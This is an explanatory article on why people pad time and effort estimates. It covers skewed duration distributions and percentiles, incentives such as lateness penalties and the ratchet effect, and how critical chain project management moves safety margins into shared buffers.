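# Padding in time and effort estimates: why people inflate figures that become promises, and whether buffers, group estimation and incentives help

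## Estimates, targets and promises

Padding is time or money that an estimator adds to a figure, without disclosing it, beyond what they believe the work needs. It can occur wherever one person forecasts work and another relies on the forecast, including in building, engineering, software and annual budgeting. Managers use these forecasts to set prices, assign staff and fix delivery dates, so a figure that began as a rough opinion can end up in a contract. Much of the research comes from software development, where most estimates rest on judgement rather than a formal model.

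A manager might ask a developer how long a new feature will take and hear "about fifteen days". If the manager then gives the customer a date fifteen working days away, the developer is late on day sixteen without having promised anything. *Buying time in software development* (Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2021) reports on observations of teams at a Brazilian software company over 38 days and interviews with twelve people at five companies. One team leader described much the same problem with customers, who hear "around fifteen days" and assume exactly fifteen.

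In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, Steve McConnell, who writes on software engineering, defines an estimate as a prediction of how long a project will take or what it will cost. A target is something the business wants, such as a version to demonstrate at a trade show in May, whether or not it is achievable. A commitment is a promise to deliver defined functions, at a stated quality, by a certain date. It may match the estimate, or be bolder or more cautious. The developer gave an estimate, but the manager took it as a commitment. If the customer had needed the feature by day twelve, that would have been a target, and it would not have changed how long the work takes. McConnell notes that executives who ask for an estimate often want a commitment, or a plan for hitting a target.

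A person can honestly promise a later time than they estimate. Mountain Goat Software's *Separate Estimating from Committing* gives the example of the writer's daughter, who expects to be ready to leave swimming practice at 5:15. If her father were going to drive off without her at the time she gave, she might say 5:25, to allow for a long practice or a queue at the showers. How much extra time is reasonable depends on how far the task could run over or under the estimate.

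### Why durations skew to the right

A task that hasn't been done yet has a range of possible durations, some more likely than others. Nearly all distributions of time use are right-skewed, meaning that their long tail is on the side of the long durations, according to *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book that reviews research on how people judge the length of work.

Part of the reason is that a job can overrun its estimate by any amount but can't finish early by more than the estimate itself. A job expected to take two hours can run six hours over, but it can't finish six hours early. Large projects do sometimes finish early. The T-REX infrastructure project in Denver, scheduled to take about seven years, finished 22 months ahead of schedule. But Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen have not seen a five-year project finish in two weeks, while overruns on that scale are not hard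 to find.

Delays also cause further delays, because a project that runs late is exposed for longer to whatever else can go wrong. Builders began the Sagrada Família basilica in Barcelona in 1882, had completed about 15 percent of it by 1926, and were still working on it when the civil war came. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate a less obvious effect with a runner on a windy track. Suppose the runner covers each 100-metre straight at 8 metres a second in still air, so that two straights take 25 seconds. A wind that adds 2 metres a second on one straight and takes off 2 on the other raises the total to 26.7 seconds, because the runner spends longer in the headwind than in the tailwind and so loses more time than they gain.

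Project records have the same shape. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen compared the actual effort on 42 Norwegian software projects with the effort their estimators had thought most likely, and found a long tail of overruns.

### One task and several honest answers

In a lopsided distribution, the "typical" duration can mean the mode, the median or the mean. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen explain the difference with an illustrative set of 1,000 drives to work. The most common driving time, the mode, is about 30 minutes. Half the drives take no more than about 37 minutes, which is the median. The mean is about 40 minutes because a few very long drives pull it up. A percentile is the time that a given share of drives do not exceed, so the median is also called P50. Here P90 is 55 minutes and P99 is about 70. A driver who allows 30 minutes will arrive on time only about three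 mornings in ten.

The mode, median and mean are each the most accurate by some standard. The mode is most often within five minutes of the actual time, on 36 percent of drives, compared with 30 percent for the median and 27 percent for the mean. The median has the smallest average error, nine minutes. Only the mean predicts totals accurately. Using the mode for each of 200 drives gives a total of 6,000 minutes, but the real total would be close to 8,000.

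The same arithmetic applies to project work. Suppose a task has a median duration of 10 days and follows a lognormal distribution, which Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen find fits most of the usual patterns of time use. Lognormal means that the logarithm of the duration follows the ordinary bell curve, so the task is as likely to take more than double the median as less than half of it. Half the median is 5 days less than the median, while double is 10 days more, so the long tail is on the right. If the standard deviation of the logarithm, which sets the width of the spread, is 0.5, the task will take between about 6 and 16.5 days roughly two times in three.

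| Figure | Calculation | Days | Chance of finishing within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 10 × e^(−0.5²) | 7.8 | 31% |
| Median (P50) | 10 | 10.0 | 50% |
| Mean | 10 × e^(0.5²/2) | 11.3 | 60% |
| P80 | 10 × e^(0.84 × 0.5) | 15.2 | 80% |
| P90 | 10 × e^(1.28 × 0.5) | 19.0 | 90% |

The multipliers 0.84 and 1.28 are the points on a standard bell curve below which 80 and 90 percent of cases lie. Towards the top, each additional percentage point of confidence takes more time. Going from P50 to P80 adds 5.2 days for thirty percentage points, and the next ten points add another 3.8. A promise with a one percent chance of failure would have to be 32 days, more than three times the median.

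Two colleagues who agree about every number in the table can truthfully give different figures for this task. One says eight days when asked how long it will most likely take, and the other says nineteen when asked for a date the customer can rely on. A manager who saw the figures without the questions would probably decide that one colleague was reckless or that the other was padding.

The developer's "about fifteen days" is ambiguous in the same way. If it was a P80 figure for the task above, the developer has about a four in five chance of meeting the date. If it was the most likely duration of a larger task with the same relative spread, the chance is less than one in three.

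Isegoria's *Critical Chain 2* (2007), a blog post on the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt's novel *Critical Chain*, describes how the figure people quote changes over a career. A young worker quotes the mode, and after a project or two learns to quote something nearer the median. The project manager probably wants the mean. The veteran, who has missed deadlines, adds plenty of safety. This is a caricature, but developers do mean different things by an estimate. Jørgensen had 423 developers at fourteen companies in Romania, Ukraine and Poland estimate four programming tasks and then asked them what they had meant by their estimates. For 37 percent the figure assumed few or no problems, and for 27 percent it was the most likely effort. Only 5 percent meant the median, and 9 percent meant a figure they were unlikely to exceed. The remaining 22 percent could not say exactly or meant something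 else. Sharing an employer made little difference, since the answers from the 166 developers at the company with the most participants were spread in nearly the same way.

Because Jørgensen asked the question afterwards, some developers may have been guessing at what they had meant, which would not make their estimates any easier to use. Only 43 percent of the developers said they always tell the recipient what kind of estimate they are giving, and Jørgensen suspects that even this figure is too high because some gave the answer they thought was expected.

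### Padding and contingency

Suppose a planner wants to promise the example task for day 19. Contingency means entering the task at 10 days and adding a nine-day reserve after it, labelled as a reserve. Entering the task at 19 days without explaining the figure is padding if the planner believes the work needs 10. Both plans have the same date and, on the day the planner makes the promise, the same protection. But other people can see the nine days, argue about them or decide to use them for a different task only in the first plan.

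The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, builds this distinction into its guidance on schedules. Under its *Best Practices Checklist*, planners give each activity its most likely duration, without padding or a margin for risk, and managers may not cut that duration arbitrarily to suit a programme's needs. GAO's *Schedule Contingency* places the margin between the day the last activity should finish and the day the organisation has committed to, and bases the margin's size on a risk analysis at a chosen level of certainty. Everyone can then see the margin shrink when an activity slips.

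A reserve can be disclosed to some people and hidden from others, even within one firm. A team leader told Matsubara and colleagues that when a developer says 15 days, the customer may hear 17. The leader knows about the two extra days but the customer does not, and in some teams neither do the developers. *Contingency when proposing IT service projects*, a paper for suppliers, warns that it is very dangerous to hide contingency from part of the supplier's own estimating or management team.

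The definition of padding is also unclear, because it refers to what the estimator believes the work "needs", and the table above has no row for that. The sensible reading of "needs" is the estimator's honest answer to the question that was asked. Nineteen days is a fair answer if the manager asked for a safe date, but it is padding if the manager asked for an even-odds figure and the estimator gave a P90 without saying so.

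An outsider who sees only "19 days" can therefore tell very little about how the estimator reached it. The estimator may think the task has an even chance of being finished in ten days and have added another nine without saying so. But a cautious estimator could also honestly give 19 days as the P90 of that task. Someone who knows that the change touches a troublesome part of the system, and will probably overrun any ordinary allowance, could give it as the P50 of a task nearly twice the size. It is also roughly the P80 of a task with the same ten-day median and a log standard deviation of about 0.76 instead of 0.5, which is how the work might look to somebody new to it. One developer told Matsubara and colleagues of adding a great deal to estimates at a new company because its code was unfamiliar. People also correct for their past errors. A software professional whom Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen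 interviewed would feel that a job needed 40 hours, remember that such feelings were usually far too low, and say 60. By the definition this is not padding, since the speaker believes the 60.

Knowing how long the work took does not settle whether the estimate was padded. An honest P90 should finish early nine times in ten, so an early finish is poor evidence of padding. In *Software effort estimation terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) describe a Norwegian software organisation where they had asked estimators to record the "most likely effort" for each project. Many recorded something else, typically the most likely effort plus a buffer of 10 to 20 percent. Projects with most-likely estimates overran by 11 percent on average, while those with a buffer came in 8 percent under. Once the researchers removed the buffers, the second group had also overrun, by about 10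 percent. The two groups had been about equally optimistic, which the researchers could see only because the estimators had described how they reached their figures. The comparison covered one organisation and left out projects that nobody could classify.

Teams can also change the work to fit the date. One of the three researchers had worked on a project that fell two weeks behind schedule but still delivered every function by its fixed deadline, because the team cut testing. The schedule estimate would have looked accurate to an outsider.

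### Four views of padding

Writers on estimation disagree about what padding is for and how much it matters. Some consider it a reasonable response to being penalized more for finishing late than for finishing early. Goldratt thought the safety margin was useful but in the wrong place. According to Eight to Late's *An introduction to the critical chain method*, he held that typical estimates lie at P80 or P90. His method, critical chain, moves the safety margin from individual tasks into a shared buffer. Matsubara and colleagues see padding as a way to make room, under pressure from customers and managers, for work that would otherwise go undone. Others think padding matters less than overoptimism, because most estimates for sizeable projects are too low.

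Some of the disagreement is about facts. People dispute whether working estimates usually contain spare time and, if they do, how large a shared buffer must be once that time is removed from individual tasks. They also dispute whether critical chain delivers the benefits claimed for it in practice. Those who want franker estimates disagree about whether people estimate more honestly in a group than alone, and whether a pay scheme or a norm of honesty can persuade someone who believes a task will take ten days to say so.

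## Why penalties for lateness lead people to quote longer times

A developer who delivers five days late may have to explain the delay to a customer, and it may come up again at the next pay review. Delivering five days early usually matters less, though the manager may wonder whether the quote was too long, or a colleague may have waited when they could have started sooner. A developer who knows this has a good reason to quote more time than the work will probably take, without being lazy or wanting to deceive anyone.

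### The best quote when lateness costs more

Suppose each day late costs the estimator an amount b, and each day early costs a smaller amount a. The estimator has a quote in mind and is wondering whether to add a day. If the work was going to fit the shorter quote anyway, the extra day means finishing one more day early, at a cost of a. If the work was going to overrun, the extra day removes a day of lateness and saves b. Write F(q) for the chance that the work takes no more than q days. Lengthening the quote pays as long as the expected saving, b × (1 − F(q)), is larger than the expected cost, a × F(q). The best quote is the one at which they balance:

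F(q) = b / (a + b)

If the penalty for a day late equals the penalty for a day early, the best quote is the median. If it is four times as large, the best quote is P80, the time the task has an 80% chance of meeting, and if it is nine times as large, the best quote is P90. For the example task, which has a median of ten days, P80 is 15.2 days and P90 is 19 days.

The table below shows the average results of three quotes for that task. A job finished early or on time counts as zero days late, and finishing one day early has a cost of 1.

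| Quote | Average days late | Average days early | Cost if b = 4a | Cost if b = 9a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 days (P50) | 2.8 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 27.0 |
| 15.2 days (P80) | 1.1 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 14.9 |
| 19.0 days (P90) | 0.6 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 13.3 |

The median is the worst of the three under either penalty. A longer quote may suit the organisation too, if a late delivery would cost it several times as much as an early one. The problem arises when the estimator's losses from early and late delivery differ from the organisation's. A firm that loses as much from a day of idle staff as from a day of delay would want the ten-day figure, but its developers will quote 19 days if they expect lateness to hurt them nine times as much as earliness.

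The formula holds only if the penalty grows with each day late. If every late finish draws the same reprimand, the best quote also depends on the shape of the distribution, but the estimator still has a reason to go above the median if the reprimand is serious enough. People outside project work also pad their estimates. In *Hidden inefficiency*, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2022) cite research on restaurant hostesses who overstated waiting times because they thought a wait longer than promised would annoy customers more than a shorter one would please them.

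### Cuts and layers of approval

A manager who suspects that estimates contain spare time can cut them, but people then learn to ask for more time than they need. If the manager takes 20 percent off every estimate, someone who needs 10 days has to ask for 12.5, and if the manager halves every estimate, they have to ask for 20. Under the 20 percent cut, an honest colleague who asks for 10 days gets 8, and on the example task has only about a one in three chance of finishing in that time.

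It is hard for estimators to stop padding or managers to stop cutting unless the other side stops too. An estimator who honestly asks for ten days while the manager still cuts 20% gets only eight, and a manager who stops cutting while the estimator still pads allows 12.5 days for a ten-day job. If both guess correctly, the work still gets its ten days, which may be why the habit lasts. But the manager has to guess how much each person has added. Two people who ask for 12.5 days will both get 10, although one of them may need the full 12.5.

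Rob Thomsett, an IT consultant, learned to double his estimates from a colleague in 1968. According to Thomsett International's *Estimation Games*, a boss halved the first estimate he submitted. Thomsett then began quadrupling his estimates, which left twice the original figure after the cut, and was surprised that he always needed that much time. If so, his original guesses were much too low, and the boss's cuts removed time the work needed. Novices do worst, because a boss who expects everyone to quadruple will cut three quarters from every estimate. A novice who has only doubled a five-day task ends up with two and a half days.

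Jeffrey Pinto, a management professor, gives a similar account in *Some constraints on the theory of constraints* (1999). Pinto writes that padding of up to 200 percent is common, and that top managers know about it and frequently cut the estimates. Pinto also recalls a saying of the consultant Bob Graham, that people won't give serious estimates to a manager who doesn't take their estimates seriously. Both accounts draw on experience, and neither writer measured how often managers cut estimates or by how much.

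Managers can also add time. In *Critical Chain Project Management Reduces Project Lead Time*, Woeppel describes estimates growing as they pass up through several layers of management, because each manager treats the figure as a commitment and wants to protect their own performance. Woeppel runs a firm that installs critical chain, and offers no data. Small additions compound, even if no manager knows what the others added. If three layers each add 10 percent, 10 days becomes 10 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 13.3 days, which raises the chance of finishing the example task in time from 50 to about 72 percent. If the developer had already quoted the P80 figure of 15.2 days, the same additions would take it to 20.3 days, which is beyond P90.

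Some managers keep the margin for themselves. In what Thomsett calls the "reverse doubling option", the boss tells the team that a system is due on January 1 when the client doesn't need it until March 1. The team can't tell whether a date is real, so it has one more reason to pad its estimates.

### Why people hide early finishes

A manager can work out the right allowance from earlier jobs only if people report early finishes, and they have a reason not to. Someone who reports finishing a job in ten days when the allowance was 15 may get only ten days for the next one. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets move up after a good result and don't easily move back. In *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) analysed how an enterprise weighs the reward for doing well now against the harder targets that will follow.

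On the example task, reducing the allowance from 15.2 days to 10 would raise average lateness from 1.1 days to 2.8 on every later job of the same kind, while the credit for finishing early comes only once. Pinto describes the likely response, in which someone who estimated five days and finished in four waits the extra day before handing over the work. The record then shows that the task took the five days estimated, which looks to the manager like good evidence that the estimate was right.

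The project also loses time. Chen and Hall (2021), in *Incentive schemes for resolving Parkinson's Law in project management*, observe that work finished early can't offset work that runs late if people hold it until its deadline. If a worker with a 15.2-day allowance never hands over early, the example task will reach the next person after 16.3 days on average, although the work takes an average of 11.3 days.

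Laboratory experiments have found the ratchet effect in workers' output, though not in their estimates. In *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, Cardella and Depew (2018) paid participants by the piece for real work. Participants held back when their individual output would affect what the experimenters expected of them later. When the experimenters judged output by group, participants held back very little unless they could communicate. Cardella and Depew attributed the difference to free riding, since one person's restraint does little to keep the group's target low. An allowance based on a team's average record might therefore give each member less reason to hide an early finish, as long as the members don't discuss it.

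In another experiment, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market and almost none when there was. A plausible reason is that if an employer responds to fast work by demanding more, the worker can move to one that pays for speed. Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret, because the tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where there isn't one, as Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show with a model in *The Ratchet Effect*.

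### What the manager can't see

Cutting and ratcheting are both attempts to make up for missing information, because the person who will do the work usually knows more about it than the person who approves the time. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a client or manager, relies on an agent who knows or does things that the principal can't observe.

*The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (Douthit and Stevens, 2015) bases its experiments on a budgeting model by Antle and Eppen. In the model, a subordinate learns exactly what a project will cost, while the superior knows only the range of possible costs and their probabilities. The subordinate keeps any difference between the approved budget and the real cost. If both care only about their own wealth and leisure, the subordinate will ask for the largest budget possible, whatever the real cost.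 In days, if the manager would approve anything up to 19, a worker who knows that the job will take 10 asks for 19 to gain nine spare days, not to allow for uncertainty.

Career concerns can also lead people to quote longer times, even without a bonus or a contractual penalty. A manager who can't see how hard the work was, or how hard somebody tried, may judge people by whether they met their dates. Lorko and colleagues note that projects delivered on time rarely arouse suspicion. A developer who quotes 19 days and takes 19 may therefore look more reliable than one who quotes 10 and takes 13, even though the second finished six days sooner. Career concerns can also discourage padding, because someone hoping for promotion may want to be known as fast.

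Bayiz and Corbett (2005), in *Coordination and Incentive Contracts in Project Management under Asymmetric Information*, explain why a project manager might still penalise lateness. In their model, the manager can see how long a subcontractor took but not how much effort they made. A fixed price gives the subcontractor no reason to hurry, so the manager does better by tying pay to duration. But a subcontractor who dislikes risk will want compensation for pay that depends partly on luck, so the manager should pass on a smaller share of the cost of delay when the task is more unpredictable. For tasks done one after another, if the best share is a half, doubling the standard deviation of the duration reduces it to a fifth. The model doesn't include quoted durations, so it can't show how much people would pad. But it suggests that heavy penalties make least sense for unpredictable work, which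 is also where a cautious quote adds the most days.

Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, ask what contract a sponsor should offer when it can't check a contractor's reports of setbacks. The contractor could spend the sponsor's money on something else and blame the lost time on a setback that never happened. The best contract sets a time budget and pays a larger reward the more of that time is left at delivery. Although the contract is designed to guard against false reports, its time budget is longer than the project's expected duration in all but one limiting case. Both sides can see the extra time in the contract, so it is contingency rather than hidden padding. The sponsor can't refuse all extensions, because a contractor who suffered a setback too late to recover would stop working and let the remaining time run out. It also can't grant every request,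 because the contractor could invent setbacks. After a late setback, it therefore extends or cancels the project at random, with probabilities set in advance.

### Testing the argument

If one-sided penalties cause padding, people should pad less where managers forgive lateness. Reducing b from four times a to twice a would lower the best quote for the example task from 15.2 days to 12.4. A case at Roto Frank, a German maker of window and door hardware, loosely fits this prediction. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Accelerating Projects by Encouraging Help* describes a formal process there that encouraged workers to ask for and give help, and tried to make it safe to admit problems. Projects became measurably faster with no change in formal incentives. Less padding could have contributed, but so could the help itself.

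People should also pad less when nobody is bound by the estimate. Lorko and colleagues' laboratory results fit this prediction poorly. They asked people to estimate how long they would need to mark every letter S in five tables, and then to do the work. When pay depended only on the accuracy of the estimate, estimates were 51 seconds longer than when it also depended on speed, and the work took 24 seconds longer. But a separate group who received a flat fee gave the longest estimates. In the first round they estimated 523 seconds on average for work that took 355. Removing the penalty did not produce accurate figures, though this group also spent the least time on their estimates, so they may have been guessing carelessly rather than padding.

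In the accuracy-only condition, the penalty was the same for a second early as for a second late, so by the simple formula people should have quoted the median. But participants could check the elapsed time and slow down to avoid finishing early. When people can stretch the work to fit the quote, a is close to zero, b/(a + b) is close to one, and the best quote is about as long as the manager will accept. One participant, who expected to need about six minutes, allowed eight when rewarded only for accuracy and seven when also rewarded for speed.

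The same reasoning leads to low quotes when a long one could lose the work. Suppose each extra day quoted carries a penalty of w for the lower chance of winning the job, however long the job then takes. The best quote is then the percentile (b − w)/(a + b). If b is four times a, the best quote is P80 when w is zero, the median when w is 1.5 times a, and P20 (6.6 days on the example task) when w is three times a.

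Bayiz and Corbett describe a contract in which competition probably kept the quoted time down. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake damaged two Los Angeles freeways, one contractor promised to reopen one of them in six months, when others had projected at least 18. The contractor would pay $200,000 for each day late and receive $200,000 for each day early. Each extra day in the promised schedule was therefore worth $200,000 to the contractor, which without rivals would have had a strong reason to promise a much later date. The freeway reopened more than two months ahead of schedule, but the contractor had also spent money on speed, including full-time inspectors on the site and express shipping when materials were late, so the early finish doesn't prove that the six months contained padding.

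Penalties are only part of the reason projects are slow. *Work More Tomorrow* shows computationally that present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the effort of working today, can account for a significant part of project delay that Parkinson's law doesn't explain. A worker who keeps putting off the start may use up a generous time allowance without planning to.

Many people also dislike lying. Douthit and Stevens report that subordinates in budgeting experiments often care about honesty, which the model of pure self-interest leaves out. Some of Lorko and colleagues' participants saw how to exploit the accuracy payment but made little use of it, presumably because it felt dishonest. For people like them, the b/(a + b) figure will overstate how much they pad.

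## Critical chain: moving safety from tasks to a shared buffer

If people pad their estimates as much as they have reason to, most projects should finish early, yet many finish late. In his 1997 novel *Critical Chain*, Goldratt argued that people use up the spare time in each task before the project needs it, so he wanted to move that time into a shared buffer.

Goldratt was already known for the theory of constraints, a method for running factories. It is based on the idea that a bottleneck limits the output of the whole system, so managers should find the bottleneck, get as much as possible out of it and fit everything else around it. The Norwegian oil company Statoil asked him to apply the theory to projects, according to APM's *Senior Managers' and Project Managers' Guide to Critical Chain* (2024), a handbook from a British professional body that recommends the method. Statoil's planners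 used the critical path, the longest sequence of dependent tasks, which sets the length of a project. Goldratt noticed that a late task on this path delayed the whole project, but an early one often didn't help. Advanced Projects Institute (2000) reports that he and his associates had been refining the project method since the early 1990s.

### How safety enters estimates and how people lose it

O'Reilly's *The Critical Chain Approach*, a textbook summary, lists three sources of safety time. First, people who remember jobs that went badly quote a duration they would meet 80 to 90 percent of the time. Second, managers at each level add a margin. Third, people ask for extra time when they expect a cut.

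If two managers each add 15 percent and people allow for a 25 percent cut, these additions raise the example task's estimate from its P80 figure of 15.2 days to 26.8. After the cut, the task still has about 20 days, twice its median of ten.

Some of this time is lost before the work begins, because people with comfortable deadlines put off starting. Writers on critical chain call this student syndrome. Joel on Software (2002) illustrates it with a university course that allowed a week for a hard problem set, where some students ended up working through the last two nights. The 19 days allowed for the example task are a P90 figure, but a worker who starts nine days late has ten days left and only an even chance of finishing on time.

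More time is lost after work starts. The British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson observed that work expands to fill the time available, which is now called Parkinson's law. A person who could hand over the work after ten days spends the other nine polishing it or adding features that nobody requested. In the records, this looks the same as student syndrome, because both tasks finish on their due date. But someone who is polishing has already done the essential work and could stop if the project needed it, while someone who started late has no time left if something goes wrong.

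Goldratt also blamed multitasking. Suppose one person has three tasks of four days each. Done one at a time, the tasks finish on days 4, 8 and 12. If the person rotates between them daily, they finish on days 10, 11 and 12, so two tasks are later and none is earlier. Time lost in switching would delay all three. APM puts that loss as high as 40 percent of productivity, but the paper it cites is about distraction and memory, not project work.

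Some multitasking is useful, however. Trietsch (2005), in *Why a Critical Path By Any Other Name Would Smell Less Sweet?*, gives the example of a manager in the middle of a very long task while three projects wait for preliminary approval. The manager should probably stop and deal with them. Herroelen and Leus (2000), in *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling*, point out that interrupting one activity for another can sometimes shorten a project.

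Finally, projects lose the time that people gain by finishing early. Pinto quotes Goldratt's remark that an advance in one step "is usually wasted", while a delay passes in full to the next step. Workers sometimes hide an early finish to protect their next allowance. Even when they don't, the next person may not hear that the work is ready, or may decide not to start before the scheduled date, as Filiatrault and Peterson (2000) note in *Five behaviors that can reduce schedule risk*.

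### Delay where tasks meet

Projects also lose time where parallel tasks join, even if everyone works promptly and reports honestly. If two independent tasks each have a 50 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 25 percent. With three tasks, it falls to 12.5 percent. Safe estimates help less than people might expect. *Buffering against risk* (Patrick, 2001) gives the example of six inputs that each have a 90 percent chance of being on time. The chance that all six are on time is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent.

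The average wait also grows when a task depends on two others running side by side. The example task takes 11.3 days on average, but the slower of two such tasks takes 14.5 days on average. A planner who adds up average durations along a single path will underestimate the average wait by 3.2 days.

### Building the schedule

A critical chain planner starts with two estimates of each task's duration. As Patrick describes them, the safe estimate is one a person would commit to, and the aggressive estimate is achievable but too risky to promise. For a risky task, the safe estimate may be two, three or four times the aggressive one.

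People who are new to the method may hesitate to give the shorter figure, so planners often halve the safe one. TOCICO's *2nd edition CC terms*, a glossary from the certification body for the theory of constraints, treats halving as a starting point until people are comfortable giving P50 figures themselves. The justification is that P80 can be as much as twice P50 when the distribution is strongly skewed. The example task is less skewed. Halving its P90 figure leaves 9.5 days and a 46 percent chance of finishing in time, close to the intended even chance, while halving its P80 figure leaves 7.6 days and a 29 percent chance. Filiatrault and Peterson say planners shouldn't halve estimates for tasks that take a fixed time, such as drying paint or curing concrete.

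Advocates of the method define an aggressive estimate in different ways. TOCICO means a P50 figure, so about half the tasks should finish early and offset some of the late ones. APM suggests a best-case figure and expects only a few tasks to beat it. Nearly every task will then use some of the shared reserve.

Suppose a small software project has four tasks. Somebody designs the product, a developer builds the customer screens, the same developer builds the reports, and a tester checks everything together. The screens and the reports both depend on the design but not on each other.

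| Task | Safe estimate (days) | Halved estimate (days) | Safety removed (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Screens | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Reports | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Testing | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Based on task dependencies alone, the longest path runs through design, screens and testing, and takes 24 days. But the developer can't build the screens and the reports at the same time. Once the planner puts them one after the other, the longest sequence, called the critical chain, includes all four tasks and takes 30 days.

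Resolving such conflicts is harder on a larger project. Planners first schedule every task as late as possible and then, where two tasks need the same person or machine, move one of them earlier. The order they choose affects the length of the project. Goldratt thought the differences too small to matter because in each case they were less than half the project buffer. Herroelen and Leus cite a test of seven commercial scheduling packages on 160 problems, in which the schedules were on average 5.8 percent longer than the best possible. On a 30-day chain that is less than two days, which supports Goldratt's view. But the worst schedule was 52 percent longer than the best possible, which is more than any sensible buffer could absorb.

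The planner then adds the project buffer. The usual rule is to put back half of the safety removed, so 15 of the 30 days go at the end of the chain and the team promises delivery on day 45 instead of day 60. The buffer is a third of the promised duration. Ching, in *Critical Chain Scheduling for Software Projects*, applies the same rule to six tasks of eight days each, reducing a 48-day plan to 36. Other ways of sizing a buffer can give quite different answers.

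Fifteen days may be enough because the four tasks are unlikely to all go badly. If every safe estimate is a P90 and the tasks are independent, all four will overrun in only one project in 10,000. APM compares the buffer to insurance, which costs much less than rebuilding a house because most houses don't burn down. The comparison is weaker if a single cause, such as an unfamiliar system, slows all four tasks.

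The team should still expect to use some of the buffer. If the halved estimates are true medians and the tasks have the same relative spread as the example task, the chain will take 34 days on average, because the mean of a skewed distribution is above its median. An ordinary project would therefore use about four of the buffer's 15 days.

A colleague also has to prepare test data, with a safe estimate of 16 days and an aggressive estimate of eight. The tester needs the data on day 24. The planner puts a four-day feeding buffer, half the aggressive estimate, between the data preparation and the testing, so the colleague starts on day 12. Many planners would have the colleague start at once. Filiatrault and Peterson argue that starting later avoids redoing work when the requirements change and gives the work less time to expand.

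Sometimes a side chain and its buffer need more time than is available. If preparing the data took 18 days and needed a nine-day buffer, the colleague would have to start three days before the project did. Some critical chain authorities would delay the critical chain to make room. Trietsch objects that this loses time for certain to avoid a risk of losing the same amount or less. He would start both chains at once and enlarge the project buffer if necessary.

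### Running the project without task deadlines

Once work begins, only the tasks at the start of each chain have scheduled start dates. People doing later tasks start as soon as the work reaches them, work on one task at a time and hand over the result when it is finished. Individual tasks have no due dates, because a due date gives people a reason to wait until that date. Shortly before the reports are ready, the project manager warns the tester to be free. Critical chain planners call this warning a resource alert or resource buffer.

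Herroelen and Leus see a practical problem with the alert. A tester who is busy with something else must either hurry that job or interrupt it, and interrupting it is the multitasking that the method is meant to prevent. They also note that the team has to work with two schedules, one that includes the buffers and one that shows when tasks can actually start. A worker who sees the schedule with buffers may relax because of them.

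An organisation with several projects also has to limit how many it runs at once. Planners identify the person, team or machine that most constrains the projects and stagger the start dates to fit its capacity. APM advises managers introducing the method to freeze their lowest-priority projects, usually at least 25 percent of the workload, so that people can finish the others.

### Managing the buffer

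Each day, the manager asks how many days of work remain on each open task. APM prefers this to asking what percentage is complete, because the last 10 percent of a task can take as long as the first 90. Ching warns that the answer will both rise and fall as the developer learns more about the work.

The manager adds the time already spent to the time remaining on the chain. Any excess over the planned 30 days has come out of the buffer. The manager then compares the percentage of the buffer used with the percentage of the chain completed, a ratio TOCICO calls the buffer burn rate. The four-task project might go as follows.

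| Day | What has happened | Chain completed | Buffer used | Burn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Design took 15 days instead of 10 | 33% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 22 | Screens took 7 days instead of 8 | 60% | 27% | 0.4 |
| 28 | After 6 days on the reports, 6 days remain | 60% | 67% | 1.1 |
| 32 | With help, the developer finishes the reports | 80% | 53% | 0.7 |
| 39 | Testing took 7 days instead of 6 | 100% | 60% | 0.6 |

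On day 28 the manager forecasts a finish on day 40, still before the promised date. But the project has used six days of buffer in six days without completing any more of the chain, so the manager finds someone to help. The project finishes on day 39, six days early, although three of its four tasks overran.

Managers usually plot the two percentages on a fever chart, with the chain completed along the bottom and the buffer used up the side. In one version that TOCICO describes, a burn rate below 1 is green, about 1 is yellow and above 1 is red, and the project manager decides how wide the yellow band should be. APM advises leaving a green project alone, preparing a recovery plan for a yellow one and carrying out the plan when a project turns red.

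Patrick compares this to statistical process control, which factories use to separate ordinary variation from real problems. When enough of the buffer remains, managers can leave a project alone even if a task runs a few days over. Trietsch agrees that monitoring the buffer is reasonable but thinks Goldratt's version ignores basic lessons of process control. If the buffer's size is arbitrary, so is the percentage of it used, and a fixed threshold may lead managers to react to noise or miss a real delay. In the example, the chart would have been red when the design finished on day 15, because half of a ten-day buffer would have been gone with only a third of the chain complete.

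Advocates and critics also disagree about whether managers should keep watching the same chain throughout the project. Leach (1999), in *Critical chain project management improves project performance*, says that the critical chain, unlike the critical path, never changes. A fixed chain keeps the team focused on the same tasks. Herroelen and Leus reply that another sequence may become the longest during the work, leaving managers focused on the wrong tasks.

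Suppose the developer in the example finishes the reports on day 19, five days early, but the test data arrive on day 23, three days after their aggressive date. The data are within their feeding buffer and the project buffer is untouched, so the chart is green, but testing waits four days for the data. A manager who had updated the plan when the earlier tasks went well could have asked the colleague to start sooner. Trietsch recommends updating the plan whenever the critical path changes, though he would let planners keep some earlier decisions about task order when stability is very important.

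### If managers penalise missed estimates

About half of all tasks with P50 estimates will run over. If the four tasks in the example are independent, the chance that all of them meet their halved estimates is one in sixteen. APM therefore says the method works only if managers don't penalise people for missing these estimates. Ching suggests the manager promise to buy the whole team lunch for a week if she ever penalises the developer, even with a dirty look.

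Filiatrault and Peterson warn that managers who keep punishing late tasks will quickly demoralise their staff, and may end up much worse off than if they had changed nothing. A developer who expected blame could previously quote 19 days for a ten-day task, but now the manager cuts that time in half and still blames the developer for finishing late.

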